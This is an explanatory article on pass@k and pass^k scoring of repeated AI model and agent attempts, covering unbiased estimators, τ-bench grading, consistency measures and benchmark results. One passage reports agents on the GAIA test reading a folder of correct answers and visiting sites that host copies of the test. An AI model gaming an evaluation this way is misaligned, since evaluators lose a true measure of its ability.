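# Pass@k and pass^k: matching AI evaluation metrics to threat models

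## What do pass@k and pass^k measure?

Pass@k and pass^k are two ways of scoring an AI model that attempts the same task several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, read aloud as "pass hat k", is the chance that all k succeed. Researchers apply both to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands, call tools and work through a task in many steps. The two scores can differ widely for the same model and task. This matters most when the task is dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, because a model can look harmless on one score and alarming on the other.

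### Why results differ from one attempt to the next

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the output should be the same every time.

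In practice, models often give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which researchers sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because of rounding. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. A different order rounds slightly differently, which occasionally changes which token ranks highest. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were the same.

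Such small differences can grow in an agent, which may take dozens of steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to check agents' fixes for 500 real software issues. With identical settings, one agent fixed 21.4% of the issues in its worst round and 26.4% in its best. Lowering the temperature to 0 did not remove the spread. Bjarnason and colleagues compared the records token by token and found that two attempts at the same issue often diverge within the first few percent of their length, after which the agent may try a quite different fix.

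### From one attempt to k attempts

An attempt is one complete try at a task from a fresh start, and a grader marks it as a success or a failure. Many papers call an attempt a "trial", "run" or "sample". The grader can be a set of software tests, another language model or a person, and every score below depends on the grader's verdicts, even when they are questionable. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

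The per-task success rate, p, is the chance that one attempt at a given task succeeds. It depends on both the task and the agent, so another model, or the same model with other tools, will have a different p on the same task. Testers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it by running many attempts and counting how many succeed. Pass@1, the figure that most published results give, is the average of p across all the tasks in a test. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that researchers too often compute pass@1 from a single attempt per task and too rarely report how many attempts they made.

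Now suppose that an agent makes k attempts at one task and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others, so that their probabilities multiply. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt has succeeded, so

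pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that every attempt succeeds takes one step less. It is p multiplied by itself k times:

pass^k = p^k

At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal p. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 1 and pass^k falls towards 0, unless p is 0 or 1.

| Per-task success rate | Score | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | pass@k | 0.100 | 0.271 | 0.651 |
| p = 0.1 | pass^k | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.0000000001 |
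| p = 0.5 | pass@k | 0.500 | 0.875 | 0.999 |
| p = 0.5 | pass^k | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| p = 0.9 | pass@k | 0.900 | 0.999 | 0.9999999999 |
| p = 0.9 | pass^k | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.349 |

Anthropic writes that by k = 10 pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0%. That is right for an agent that succeeds half the time, but too strong when the success rate is much higher or lower. An agent with p = 0.9 still has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, and an agent with p = 0.1 has only a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. These two figures add up to 100% because ten straight successes at p = 0.9 are exactly as likely as ten straight failures at p = 0.1.

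The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that the person using the model makes independent attempts. Someone who reads the error message from a failed attempt and rewrites the request is no longer doing that, and may well have a higher chance of success than the formula gives.

For a test with many tasks, evaluators apply the formula to each task and then average the results. Putting the average success rate into the formula instead generally gives a different number, because tasks differ in difficulty (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*).

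*Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on the statistics of repeated attempts, reviews G-Pass@k, one of the measures between pass@k and pass^k, which allows some failures among the k attempts. If the required share of successes is 80%, an agent can fail two of ten attempts and still pass. An agent with p = 0.9 then scores 0.93, compared with 0.35 on pass^10, so pass^10 is low at that success rate mostly because it doesn't allow even one or two failures.

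### Where the two scores come from

Pass@k grew out of the practice of grading a generated program by running it against a set of tests. Researchers used to compare the program with a reference solution, either word by word or by a looser measure of similarity. This was unreliable because a correct program can look nothing like the reference, and a program that differs from it by one character can be useless.

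*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) did this for a system that turned pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary language, into working C++. The paper's main measure was the "success rate at B", the share of cases in which the system produced an acceptable program within B trials, each allowing one call to the compiler and one run on the tests. The system's first guess was right about a quarter of the time, and with 100 trials the rate rose to 44.7%. These trials were not independent, as the attempts above were assumed to be. The system tried candidate programs in order, starting with the most probable, and its better versions used the compiler's error messages to decide which line to change next.

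The version in use today comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, by Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI (2021). They introduced Codex, a model trained to write code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They credited the metric to Kulal and colleagues, called it pass@k, and drew each attempt afresh from the model. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. They argued for counting this way because programmers also try and correct their code until the tests pass.

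Three sample problems in the paper have single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The last problem involves undoing a reshuffling of letters in groups of three. One or two attempts at it would almost certainly fail, but the formula gives a 39% chance of at least one correct program in 100 independent attempts.

A correct program among 100 samples is of little use, though, to someone who cannot tell which one it is. Chen and colleagues described pass@k as the result of using an "oracle" that knows the tests to pick the best of k samples, and they also measured performance without one. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose among 100. When they instead submitted the sample to which the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from repetition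 thus depended on a success checker, meaning a way to identify which attempt worked. Here it was a test suite, and in other settings it could be a running exploit or an expert.

The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to be right, even if each is a little worse.

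Pass^k came three years later, in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the company Sierra's test of customer-service agents. The paper argues that pass@k suits work such as coding, where results can be verified well and more attempts lead to more discoveries. An airline's booking agent, however, has to handle the same kind of request properly for one customer after another. Pass^k therefore measures the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks.

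### Estimating the scores from recorded attempts

The formulas above need p, and testers have only a record: n attempts at a task, of which c succeeded. The most direct way to measure pass@k would be to make exactly k attempts and note whether any succeeded. That yields a bare yes or no for each task, and another round might well turn out differently. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem instead, for values of k up to 100, and used them all:

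pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Yao and colleagues gave the counterpart for pass^k:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k), read as "n choose k", is the number of different groups of k items one can pick from n. It is zero when k is larger than n, so a task with fewer than k recorded successes gets an estimated pass^k of zero.

Both expressions average over every possible group of k attempts from the record. The pass@k estimate is the share of groups that contain at least one success, and the pass^k estimate is the share that contain only successes. Each group holds k separate, independent attempts, so the probability that all of them succeed is exactly p^k. Averaging over the groups preserves that expected value and reduces the noise. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true value.

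Suppose a model succeeds in three of ten attempts at a task, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to pick three attempts from the ten. In 35 of these groups, all three attempts fail. The other 85 contain at least one success, so pass@3 is 85/120, or 0.708. Only one of the 120 groups contains all three successes, so pass^3 is 1/120, or 0.008.

Skipping the counting and putting the success rate of 0.3 into the simple formulas gives biased estimates. For pass@3, the result is 1 − 0.7^3 = 0.657, which is somewhat too low. For pass^3, it is 0.3^3 = 0.027, which is more than three times the unbiased figure.

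The error comes from counting the same attempt more than once. As Milletarì and Kundu explain, the shortcut amounts to drawing an attempt from the record, putting it back and drawing again. In the invented task, there are 1,000 ways to draw three times like this, and 27 of them give three successes. But 21 of those 27 include the same successful attempt more than once, so one success is counted two or three times. Without putting anything back, the chance of drawing three successes is 3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8, because each success drawn leaves one fewer success and one fewer attempt to draw from. Repeats make all-success and all-failure draws look more common than they are, so the shortcut overestimates pass^k and underestimates pass@k.

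The same bias appears in an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose the true success rate is 0.5, there are two recorded attempts, and k = 2. The true pass^2 is then 0.25.

- A quarter of the time both attempts fail, and the shortcut gives 0.
- Half the time one succeeds, and the shortcut gives 0.25.
- A quarter of the time both succeed, and the shortcut gives 1.

The average is 0.375, which is 50% higher than the true value of 0.25. The curve of p^k bends upwards, so lucky records raise the estimate by more than unlucky ones lower it. For pass@2, the shortcut averages 0.625, below the true value of 0.75.

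Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut still underestimates pass@k even when n is more than five times k. They also noted that the underestimate shrinks as attempts accumulate, so a model can appear to improve merely because it was tested more. The difference between the shortcut and the unbiased estimator is slight when there are many attempts and k is small. The blog post *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) gives an example of 70 successes in 100 attempts, for which the shortcut gives a pass^3 of 0.343 and the unbiased estimator gives 0.339.

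An unbiased estimator can still be inaccurate on any one set of attempts, especially when k is nearly as large as n. *AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a system for testing agents, takes an agent that succeeded in eight of ten attempts and computes a pass^8 of 2.2%, which it interprets as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 0.8, that chance is about 17%. The arithmetic is correct, but with ten attempts and k = 8 the estimator can only return 0, 0.022, 0.2 or 1. Over many repetitions these estimates average 17%, though none of the four values is very close to it. Likewise, if no attempt succeeds, the estimated pass@k is zero for every k, but p may still be above zero.

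### One score under several names

The names and formulas for these scores vary, so readers need to check how each source defines them. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports "Pass³" for tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts and "Pass@3" for tasks it solved at least once. *IDA-Bench* (2025), a test of data analysis, calls the all-attempts score "pass'k". The post *Pass@k vs Pass^k* calls it "pass power k" and defines it as (c/n)^k, the biased shortcut, though it gives the unbiased formula for pass@k a few lines earlier. Two published pass^k figures may therefore rest on different formulas, and when there are few attempts, the choice of formula can change the result several times over. For the eight-in-ten agent at k = 8, the unbiased formula gives 2.2% and the shortcut gives 17%.

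### What a danger score needs besides a success rate

When the task is harmful, a model's success is a bad outcome, and the meaning of the score depends on who is making the attempts. Security specialists describe this in a threat model, which states who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and with what resources and limits. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the American standards agency NIST, notes in its draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) that misuse risk depends partly on the motivations, resources and constraints of the people who would misuse the model. It adds that public harm often requires a whole chain of tasks to succeed, and that a model may help with only some of them.

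A model might produce a working attack on a given computer system in one attempt out of ten. An intruder who can try ten times without being noticed, and who sees at once whether the attack has worked, then has a 65% chance of getting in. If the plan requires all ten attempts to succeed, the chance is one in ten billion. The model, the task and the success rate per attempt are the same in both cases, but the number of successes required is different.

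## How do agent benchmarks measure consistency across trials?

To test whether an agent can succeed several times in a row, testers need a task they can restart from the same point and grade by the same rule each time. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark for which Yao and colleagues devised pass^k, provides such tasks, and several later benchmarks reuse them or copy their design.

### A τ-bench task step by step

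Yao and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 to play the customer and gave it an instruction that the agent never saw. In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, Davis prefers whichever saves more money and wants to hear both amounts.

The agent is another language model. It has a written policy with the shop's rules, such as that customers can exchange an order only after delivery. It also has 15 software tools, most of which look up or change records. The records cover 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent can reach them only through the tools. It talks to the customer and uses the tools until the customer ends the conversation or the agent has taken 30 actions.

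A program then compares the database with the correct final version, which Yao and colleagues prepared in advance. In Davis's case the only change should be the return of the bottle. The program also checks that the agent's messages contain the two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. An attempt succeeds only if both checks pass. The agent may word its messages as it likes and look things up in any order.

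This kind of grading works only if each instruction, combined with the policy, allows exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those it rarely or never solved, looking for instructions that allowed more than one. The program still misses some mistakes. For example, an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by returning an item without first getting the customer's consent.

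There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The airline's rules are more complicated. For example, baggage allowances depend on both the cabin and the customer's membership tier.

Repeated trials of a τ-bench task use the same customer instruction, starting database, tools and policy, but the conversation varies because language models write both sides of it. Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0 and the customer at temperature 1, so most of the variation came from the customer's wording. Pass^k on τ-bench therefore measures how well an agent handles different phrasings of the same request. It does not test how the agent handles a changed database or a tool that stops working.

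In 2024 the best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks with one attempt at each. Its pass^8 in retail was just under 25%. If its chance of success had been 61.2% on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was much higher because the tasks differed in difficulty, and GPT-4o must have solved many of them almost every time.

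### Failures that are not the agent's fault

Pass^k counts every failed attempt against the agent, whatever the cause. Yao and colleagues read 40 retail conversations in which GPT-4o had failed and traced four failures to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction. Among the other 36, GPT-4o entered or gave wrong details in 20, took the wrong kind of action in nine, and dealt with only part of the request in seven.

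How much a fault outside the agent lowers pass^k depends on whether it affects the same tasks in every trial. Suppose four of the 115 retail tasks have instructions that make them impossible to pass. A perfect agent would score 96.5% at both pass^1 and pass^8, because it would fail the same four tasks every time. Now suppose the instructions are sound, but in a random 3.5% of conversations the simulated customer makes a mistake that causes the agent to fail. The perfect agent would still score 96.5% at pass^1 but only 75% at pass^8, because all eight conversations would have to be free of such mistakes.

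Simulated customers make mistakes. In one of GPT-4o's failures, the customer didn't check that a lamp the agent recommended had the right features before accepting it. Yao and colleagues reply that real customers are careless too, and that an agent should be able to handle them. That is a fair standard for a company choosing a booking agent, but it means pass^k measures the agent and the simulated customer together, so a better customer model could raise the score with no change in the agent. *τ-Voice*, a version of the test with spoken conversations, attributes 79–90% of failures to the agent and the rest to other causes.

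Wrong answer keys are a larger problem in the airline tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of the 50 tasks because an audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline test describes the errors. Some keys contain the wrong passenger details, and some require the agent to cancel flights when the policy forbids it. Other tasks refer to dates that have already passed, so no agent could do what the customer asks.

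The faulty tasks have a large effect on scores. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page reports that GPT-5.2, at a very high reasoning setting, succeeded in 51.6% of attempts on all 50 tasks and 67.7% on the 26 sound ones. These figures imply that it matched the faulty answer keys in about 34% of attempts on the other 24 tasks, so the faults did not produce the same result every time.

Other faults raise scores. The Princeton team also uses GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and work with files. *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard of results, reports that agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers and often went straight to websites that hosted copies of the test. An agent that looks up the answers will score high on both accuracy and consistency. The team has since removed the answers from the folder and blocked the common copies.

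### τ²-bench and τ³-bench

Barres, who helped develop the later versions, dates the release of τ²-bench to June 10, 2025 and τ³-bench to March 18, 2026. τ²-bench added a telecom company whose simulated customers have their own tools, for instance to change phone settings, so the agent has to guide them as well as act itself. τ³-bench added spoken conversations and a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. Harbor's catalogue entry for the test, *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026), lists 375 tasks across the shop, airline, telecom company and bank.

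The 2026 release also repaired older tasks. Sierra writes in its announcement that it corrected wrong expected actions, removed ambiguities and tightened the grading in the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many of the corrections came from an audit by Amazon, and others from outside contributors, including Anthropic. *SEATauBench* (2026), which translates the test into Southeast Asian languages, however, states that the telecom tasks did not change. Either way, airline and retail scores from before March 2026 are not directly comparable with later ones, because correcting the tasks can raise an agent's score.

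Sierra's announcement gives average success rates, which correspond to pass^1, but no pass^k results for k above 1. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning did best on the bank's tasks, with a success rate of about 25%, and reached only about 40% when Sierra gave it the exact documents it needed. Sierra says some models with lower averages were much more consistent across repeated trials, but gives no numbers. An earlier, undated Sierra review puts the best models above 80% at pass^1 in retail and says scores still fall as k grows, but not by how much.

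OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many AI providers, listed GPT-5.1 first on the τ²-bench airline tasks on November 20, 2026, with a score of 80.0%, which is also an average. OpenRouter runs the test mainly to compare providers that serve the same model, so its list is not a reliable guide to which model is best. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which describes a way to generate practice tasks for agents, reports pass^k instead. One of its models fell from 81.6% at pass^1 to 56.1% at pass^4 on the τ²-bench retail tasks.

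### One set of runs, seven scores

Pass@k and pass^k are two of several ways to summarise repeated attempts. Suppose an agent tries four tasks five times each. It solves task A five times, task B four times, task C twice and task D never. The table shows seven measures calculated from these 20 attempts.

| Measure | A (5 of 5) | B (4 of 5) | C (2 of 5) | D (0 of 5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
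| pass@1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.55 |
| pass@3 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.725 |
| pass^3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| G-Pass@3, at least two of three | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.575 |
| Cover@0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Majority vote of five | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.5 or 0.75 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.6 |

G-Pass@k allows some failures, and here it requires at least two successes in each group of three attempts. Task B has only one failure, so every group meets this threshold and B scores 1. Under pass^3, B scores 0.4 because six of the ten possible groups include the failure. G-Pass@k is the same as pass^k if every attempt must succeed, and the same as pass@k if one success is enough.

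Cover@τ is the share of tasks on which the agent's success rate is at least τ. (Here τ is a threshold, unrelated to τ-bench.) Each task either counts or does not, so the result is easy to interpret. A Cover@0.8 of 50% means the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time on half the tasks. But when each task is run only a few times, chance can put it on the wrong side of the threshold. A task with a true success rate of 0.7 would still yield at least four successes in five attempts 53% of the time, and so wrongly count as meeting a threshold of 0.8.

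A majority vote takes the agent's most common answer and grades only that. On task C the agent is right twice and wrong three times. If the three wrong answers all differ, the correct one wins with two votes, but if they are identical, it loses. Voting needs no success checker and is useful where answers are short and easy to compare, as in mathematics. It works much less well for an agent that acts on live records, because each attempt may change them before the vote, for example by cancelling a booking. The operator would have to run the attempts on copies of the database and apply only the winning result.

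*SEATauBench* divides pass^k by pass@1. For the agent in the table, with k = 3, the ratio is 0.35/0.55, or 0.64. Given one of the agent's 11 successes, picked at random, there is a 64% chance that two other attempts at the same task also succeeded. The ratio partly separates consistency from ability, because tasks the agent never solves drop out of the calculation. For example, a model that solves only one task in a hundred, but solves it every time, scores 1, the maximum.

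*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary desktop software, also sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. In the example, the agent always solves one task, sometimes solves two and never solves one. To compare two versions of an agent, the study pairs their success counts on each task and applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired data. The test can detect an improvement from one success to two on a task, which pass^k would miss if the agent made three or more attempts.

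### Princeton's consistency scores

The last row of the table comes from Rabanser and colleagues. Their outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way, whether in success or in failure. If a share p of the attempts succeed, the variance of the results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when half succeed. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

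outcome consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 for a task the agent always or never solves, and 0 for one it solves half the time. In the example, task D raises the average as much as task A, which is why the agent has an outcome consistency of 0.6 but a pass^3 of 0.35.

Princeton corrected this formula for the final version of the paper. The original overestimated the variance and gave zero to every task on which the attempts did not all agree, so a task with four successes in five counted as no more consistent than one with three. Scores on some older dashboard pages still fit the original formula, which makes them equal to the share of tasks with unanimous results. GPT-5.2 at its very high reasoning setting scores 0.440 on all 50 airline tasks and 0.538 on the 26 sound ones, or 22 and 14 unanimous tasks. Only eight of the 24 faulty tasks were therefore unanimous, so for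 this model the faulty tasks lowered both accuracy and consistency. Across the models they tested, however, Rabanser and colleagues found that removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy but did not reliably raise consistency.

Trajectory consistency measures how similar an agent's steps are across attempts, which can differ even when the outcome is the same. One version compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other compares the order of the actions. Suppose an agent looks up the customer, looks up the booking and cancels it on one attempt, but looks up the booking before the customer on another. The first version gives 1 because the mix of actions is identical. The second gives 0.33 because turning one sequence into the other takes two edits across three positions. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents generally scored higher on the mix than on the order. They consider this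 important for auditing, since an agent that takes a different route each time is harder to check and may fail in different ways. A third score, resource consistency, falls as the cost, time or number of tool calls varies more between attempts.

### Accuracy and consistency rank agents differently

The table below covers seven models on the 26 sound airline tasks. The accuracy and outcome consistency figures come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google's models and from the separate pages for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The last two columns are calculated from those figures. All seven accuracies are consistent with 78 attempts, or three per task, although Rabanser and colleagues describe five. With three attempts, a task's consistency score is 1 if all the outcomes agree and 1/9 if one differs, so the average score determines how many tasks had unanimous outcomes. The accuracy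 then narrows down how many of those were successes.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with three identical results | Tasks solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 20 | 18–19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 22 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 21 | 18–19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 16 | 12–15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 20 | 12–13 |
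| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 18 | 10–12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 19 | 1–3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is fourth in accuracy and last in outcome consistency. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, is far behind on accuracy but more consistent than either Gemini 2.5 model, because it failed 16 to 18 of the 26 tasks on every attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 have the same outcome consistency, although one reliably solves about six more tasks than the other.

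In both Gemini generations, the smaller and cheaper Flash model was more consistent than the Pro model. Rabanser and colleagues saw the same pattern with other models, and suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to approach a task. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on pass^k. Flash solved at most 12 tasks in all three trials, while Pro solved at least 12. Flash had higher outcome consistency because it failed more tasks in all three trials.

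Small differences in this table may well be due to chance. Each additional unanimous task raises outcome consistency by 0.034, so the two Gemini 2.5 models differ by only two tasks. The two kinds of ranking also differ on larger tests that use pass^k instead of outcome consistency. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of business tasks, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth at pass@1 and second at pass^20.

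### METR's task-length horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's performance as a length of time. It records how long skilled people need for each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%.

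The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, because models do better on short tasks. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour, so its odds of success on a one-hour task are 1 to 1, and those odds double each time the task length halves. The odds are then 2 to 1 at 30 minutes and 4 to 1, or 80%, at 15 minutes, so the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. On the same curve, the 99% horizon is about 36 seconds.

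*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports METR's finding that the 50% time horizon, the length of tasks that models complete half the time, doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024. But it argues that a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks can come from steady or erratic performance. The same is true at 80%. One model might solve eight out of ten 15-minute tasks every time and never solve the other two, which gives a pass^8 of 80%. Another might have an 80% chance on each of the ten, which gives a pass^8 of 17%. Both would have an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. *Beyond pass@1* therefore groups tasks by duration and measures pass^k for each group.

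## How far apart are the two scores for the same model?

The gap between pass@k and pass^k usually grows with the number of attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* presents Thinkingbox, a test of 507 office tasks. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 94% of the tasks, but all 20 times on only 13%.

### Twenty attempts at each of 507 tasks

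Thinkingbox works much like τ-bench, but its tasks are set at five invented companies: an online shop, a hotel-booking firm, a car insurer, a bank and a consultancy. At the bank and the consultancy, the agent works on the internal help desk. An attempt passes only if the final records are correct, and in 30 tasks a language model also checks what the agent told the customer or employee.

The researchers gave each of 18 models 20 attempts at every task, or 10,140 attempts per model, and restored the records before each attempt. The table shows five of the models.

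| Model | pass@20 | pass@1 | pass^20 as published | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.89% | 57.37% | 17.60% | 31 | 68 (13.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.35% | 51.70% | 10.93% | 54 | 38 (7.5%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.79% | 61.91% | 22.00% | 67 | 82 (16.2%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.09% | 66.50% | 47.53% | 106 | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.01% | 58.31% | 46.89% | 147 | 231 (45.6%) |

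With 20 attempts per task, pass@20 is the share of tasks that a model passed at least once. The unbiased pass^20, shown in brackets in the last column, is the share it passed every time. The published pass^20 is higher for four of the five models because *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses the shortcut formula, which overestimates pass^k. Under this formula, a task passed 19 times in 20 scores 0.95^20, or 0.36, and one passed 18 times scores 0.12. The researchers chose the shortcut because the unbiased formula gives zero to every task with fewer than k successes, so it barely separates models on hard tasks.

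The choice of formula affects some models more than others. Kimi K3's score drops 4.2 points when only tasks passed on every attempt count, while GPT-6 Astra's drops 1.3. The choice can also change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, passed 70 tasks every time and Kimi K3 passed 68, but the shortcut formula puts Kimi K3 ahead, 17.6% to 15.5%.

Claude Opus 5's published score is exactly 241/507. The shortcut would give that result only if Opus 5 passed no task between 15 and 19 times, which is unlikely, so the score probably comes from the unbiased formula. If so, Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by two points when both models are scored the same way, rather than by the published 0.6.

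A model may be able to solve tasks that it never passed. If its true success rate on a task is 5%, it has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

### Why models with the same average can have different gaps

Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in a little under 60% of attempts, but Kimi K3 had mixed results on 408 of the 507 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on only 129. Most of Astra's failures were on tasks it failed every time.

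Three invented models show how much this can matter. Each succeeds in half of its attempts.

| Success rates across the tasks | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every task | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 1 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Repeated attempts don't change the last model's score, because all ten attempts at a given task have the same result. Pass@1 alone therefore doesn't determine pass@10 or pass^10.

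If a model's average success rate across tasks is m, its pass^k must lie between m^k and m, and its pass@k between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k. For a given m, the gap between the two scores is widest when every task has the same success rate, and it disappears when the model either always succeeds or always fails on each task.

For two attempts, the effect has an exact form. On one task, pass^2 is p² and pass@2 is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². Let V be the variance of p between tasks, which measures how much their success rates differ. The average of p² is then m² + V, so

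pass^2 = m² + V

pass@2 = 2m − m² − V

Variation between tasks thus raises pass^2 and lowers pass@2 by the same amount. V is 0 if all tasks are equally hard for the model, and it reaches its maximum, m(1 − m), if the model either always succeeds or always fails on each task. The standard errors in *One Success Isn't Reliability* imply that V is about 85% of its maximum for GPT-6 Astra and a little under half for Kimi K3. With more than two attempts, the scores depend on the whole distribution of success rates, so the variance is no longer enough to calculate them.

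### Repeating one task or doing many different ones

Pass^20 is the chance that an agent succeeds in all 20 attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. It is not the chance of completing 20 different tasks in a row. Claude Opus 5 has a pass^20 of 47.53%, but its average success rate on a single attempt is 66.5%, so it would complete 20 tasks in a row, each picked at random from the test, with probability 0.665^20, or about 0.03%.

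The two figures differ so much because Opus 5 never passed 106 of the 507 tasks. A random queue of 20 tasks has a 99% chance of including at least one of those 106, while a single random task repeated 20 times has only a 21% chance of being one of them.

GPT-6 Astra's large lead over Kimi K3 on pass^20 also nearly disappears for such a queue. The chance of completing all 20 tasks is about 1 in 48,000 for Astra and 1 in 67,000 for Kimi K3. AgentWorld describes pass^8 as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, which is therefore correct only if all eight ask for the same thing.

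The same distinction applies to pass@k, but in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra has a 71% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at one randomly chosen task. With one attempt at each of five randomly chosen tasks, that chance would be about 99%. Someone who needs only one success, on any task, can do much better by switching tasks than by repeating one.

### Gaps in coding and data analysis

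Other tests with fewer attempts also show large gaps. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two kinds of agent software and at two temperatures, for 60,000 attempts in all.

DeepSWE-preview, a model with extra training for coding, fixed 34.4% of the issues on an average attempt (its pass@1). Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If all the issues had been equally hard for it, the same average would have produced a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. Devstral-2, a larger model from Mistral, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

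DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 and pass^5 are 37.4 points apart. Bjarnason and colleagues report gaps of up to 24.9 points between the best and worst case, but that figure is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, not the full gap between pass@5 and pass^5.

The 24.9-point gain came from Devstral-2 in the second kind of agent software, at temperature 0. It averaged 35.4% there with a single attempt and scored 60.3% with five. In the first kind of software, at the same temperature, it averaged 63.8% with a single attempt. The gap therefore depends on the whole agent, including the software around the model.

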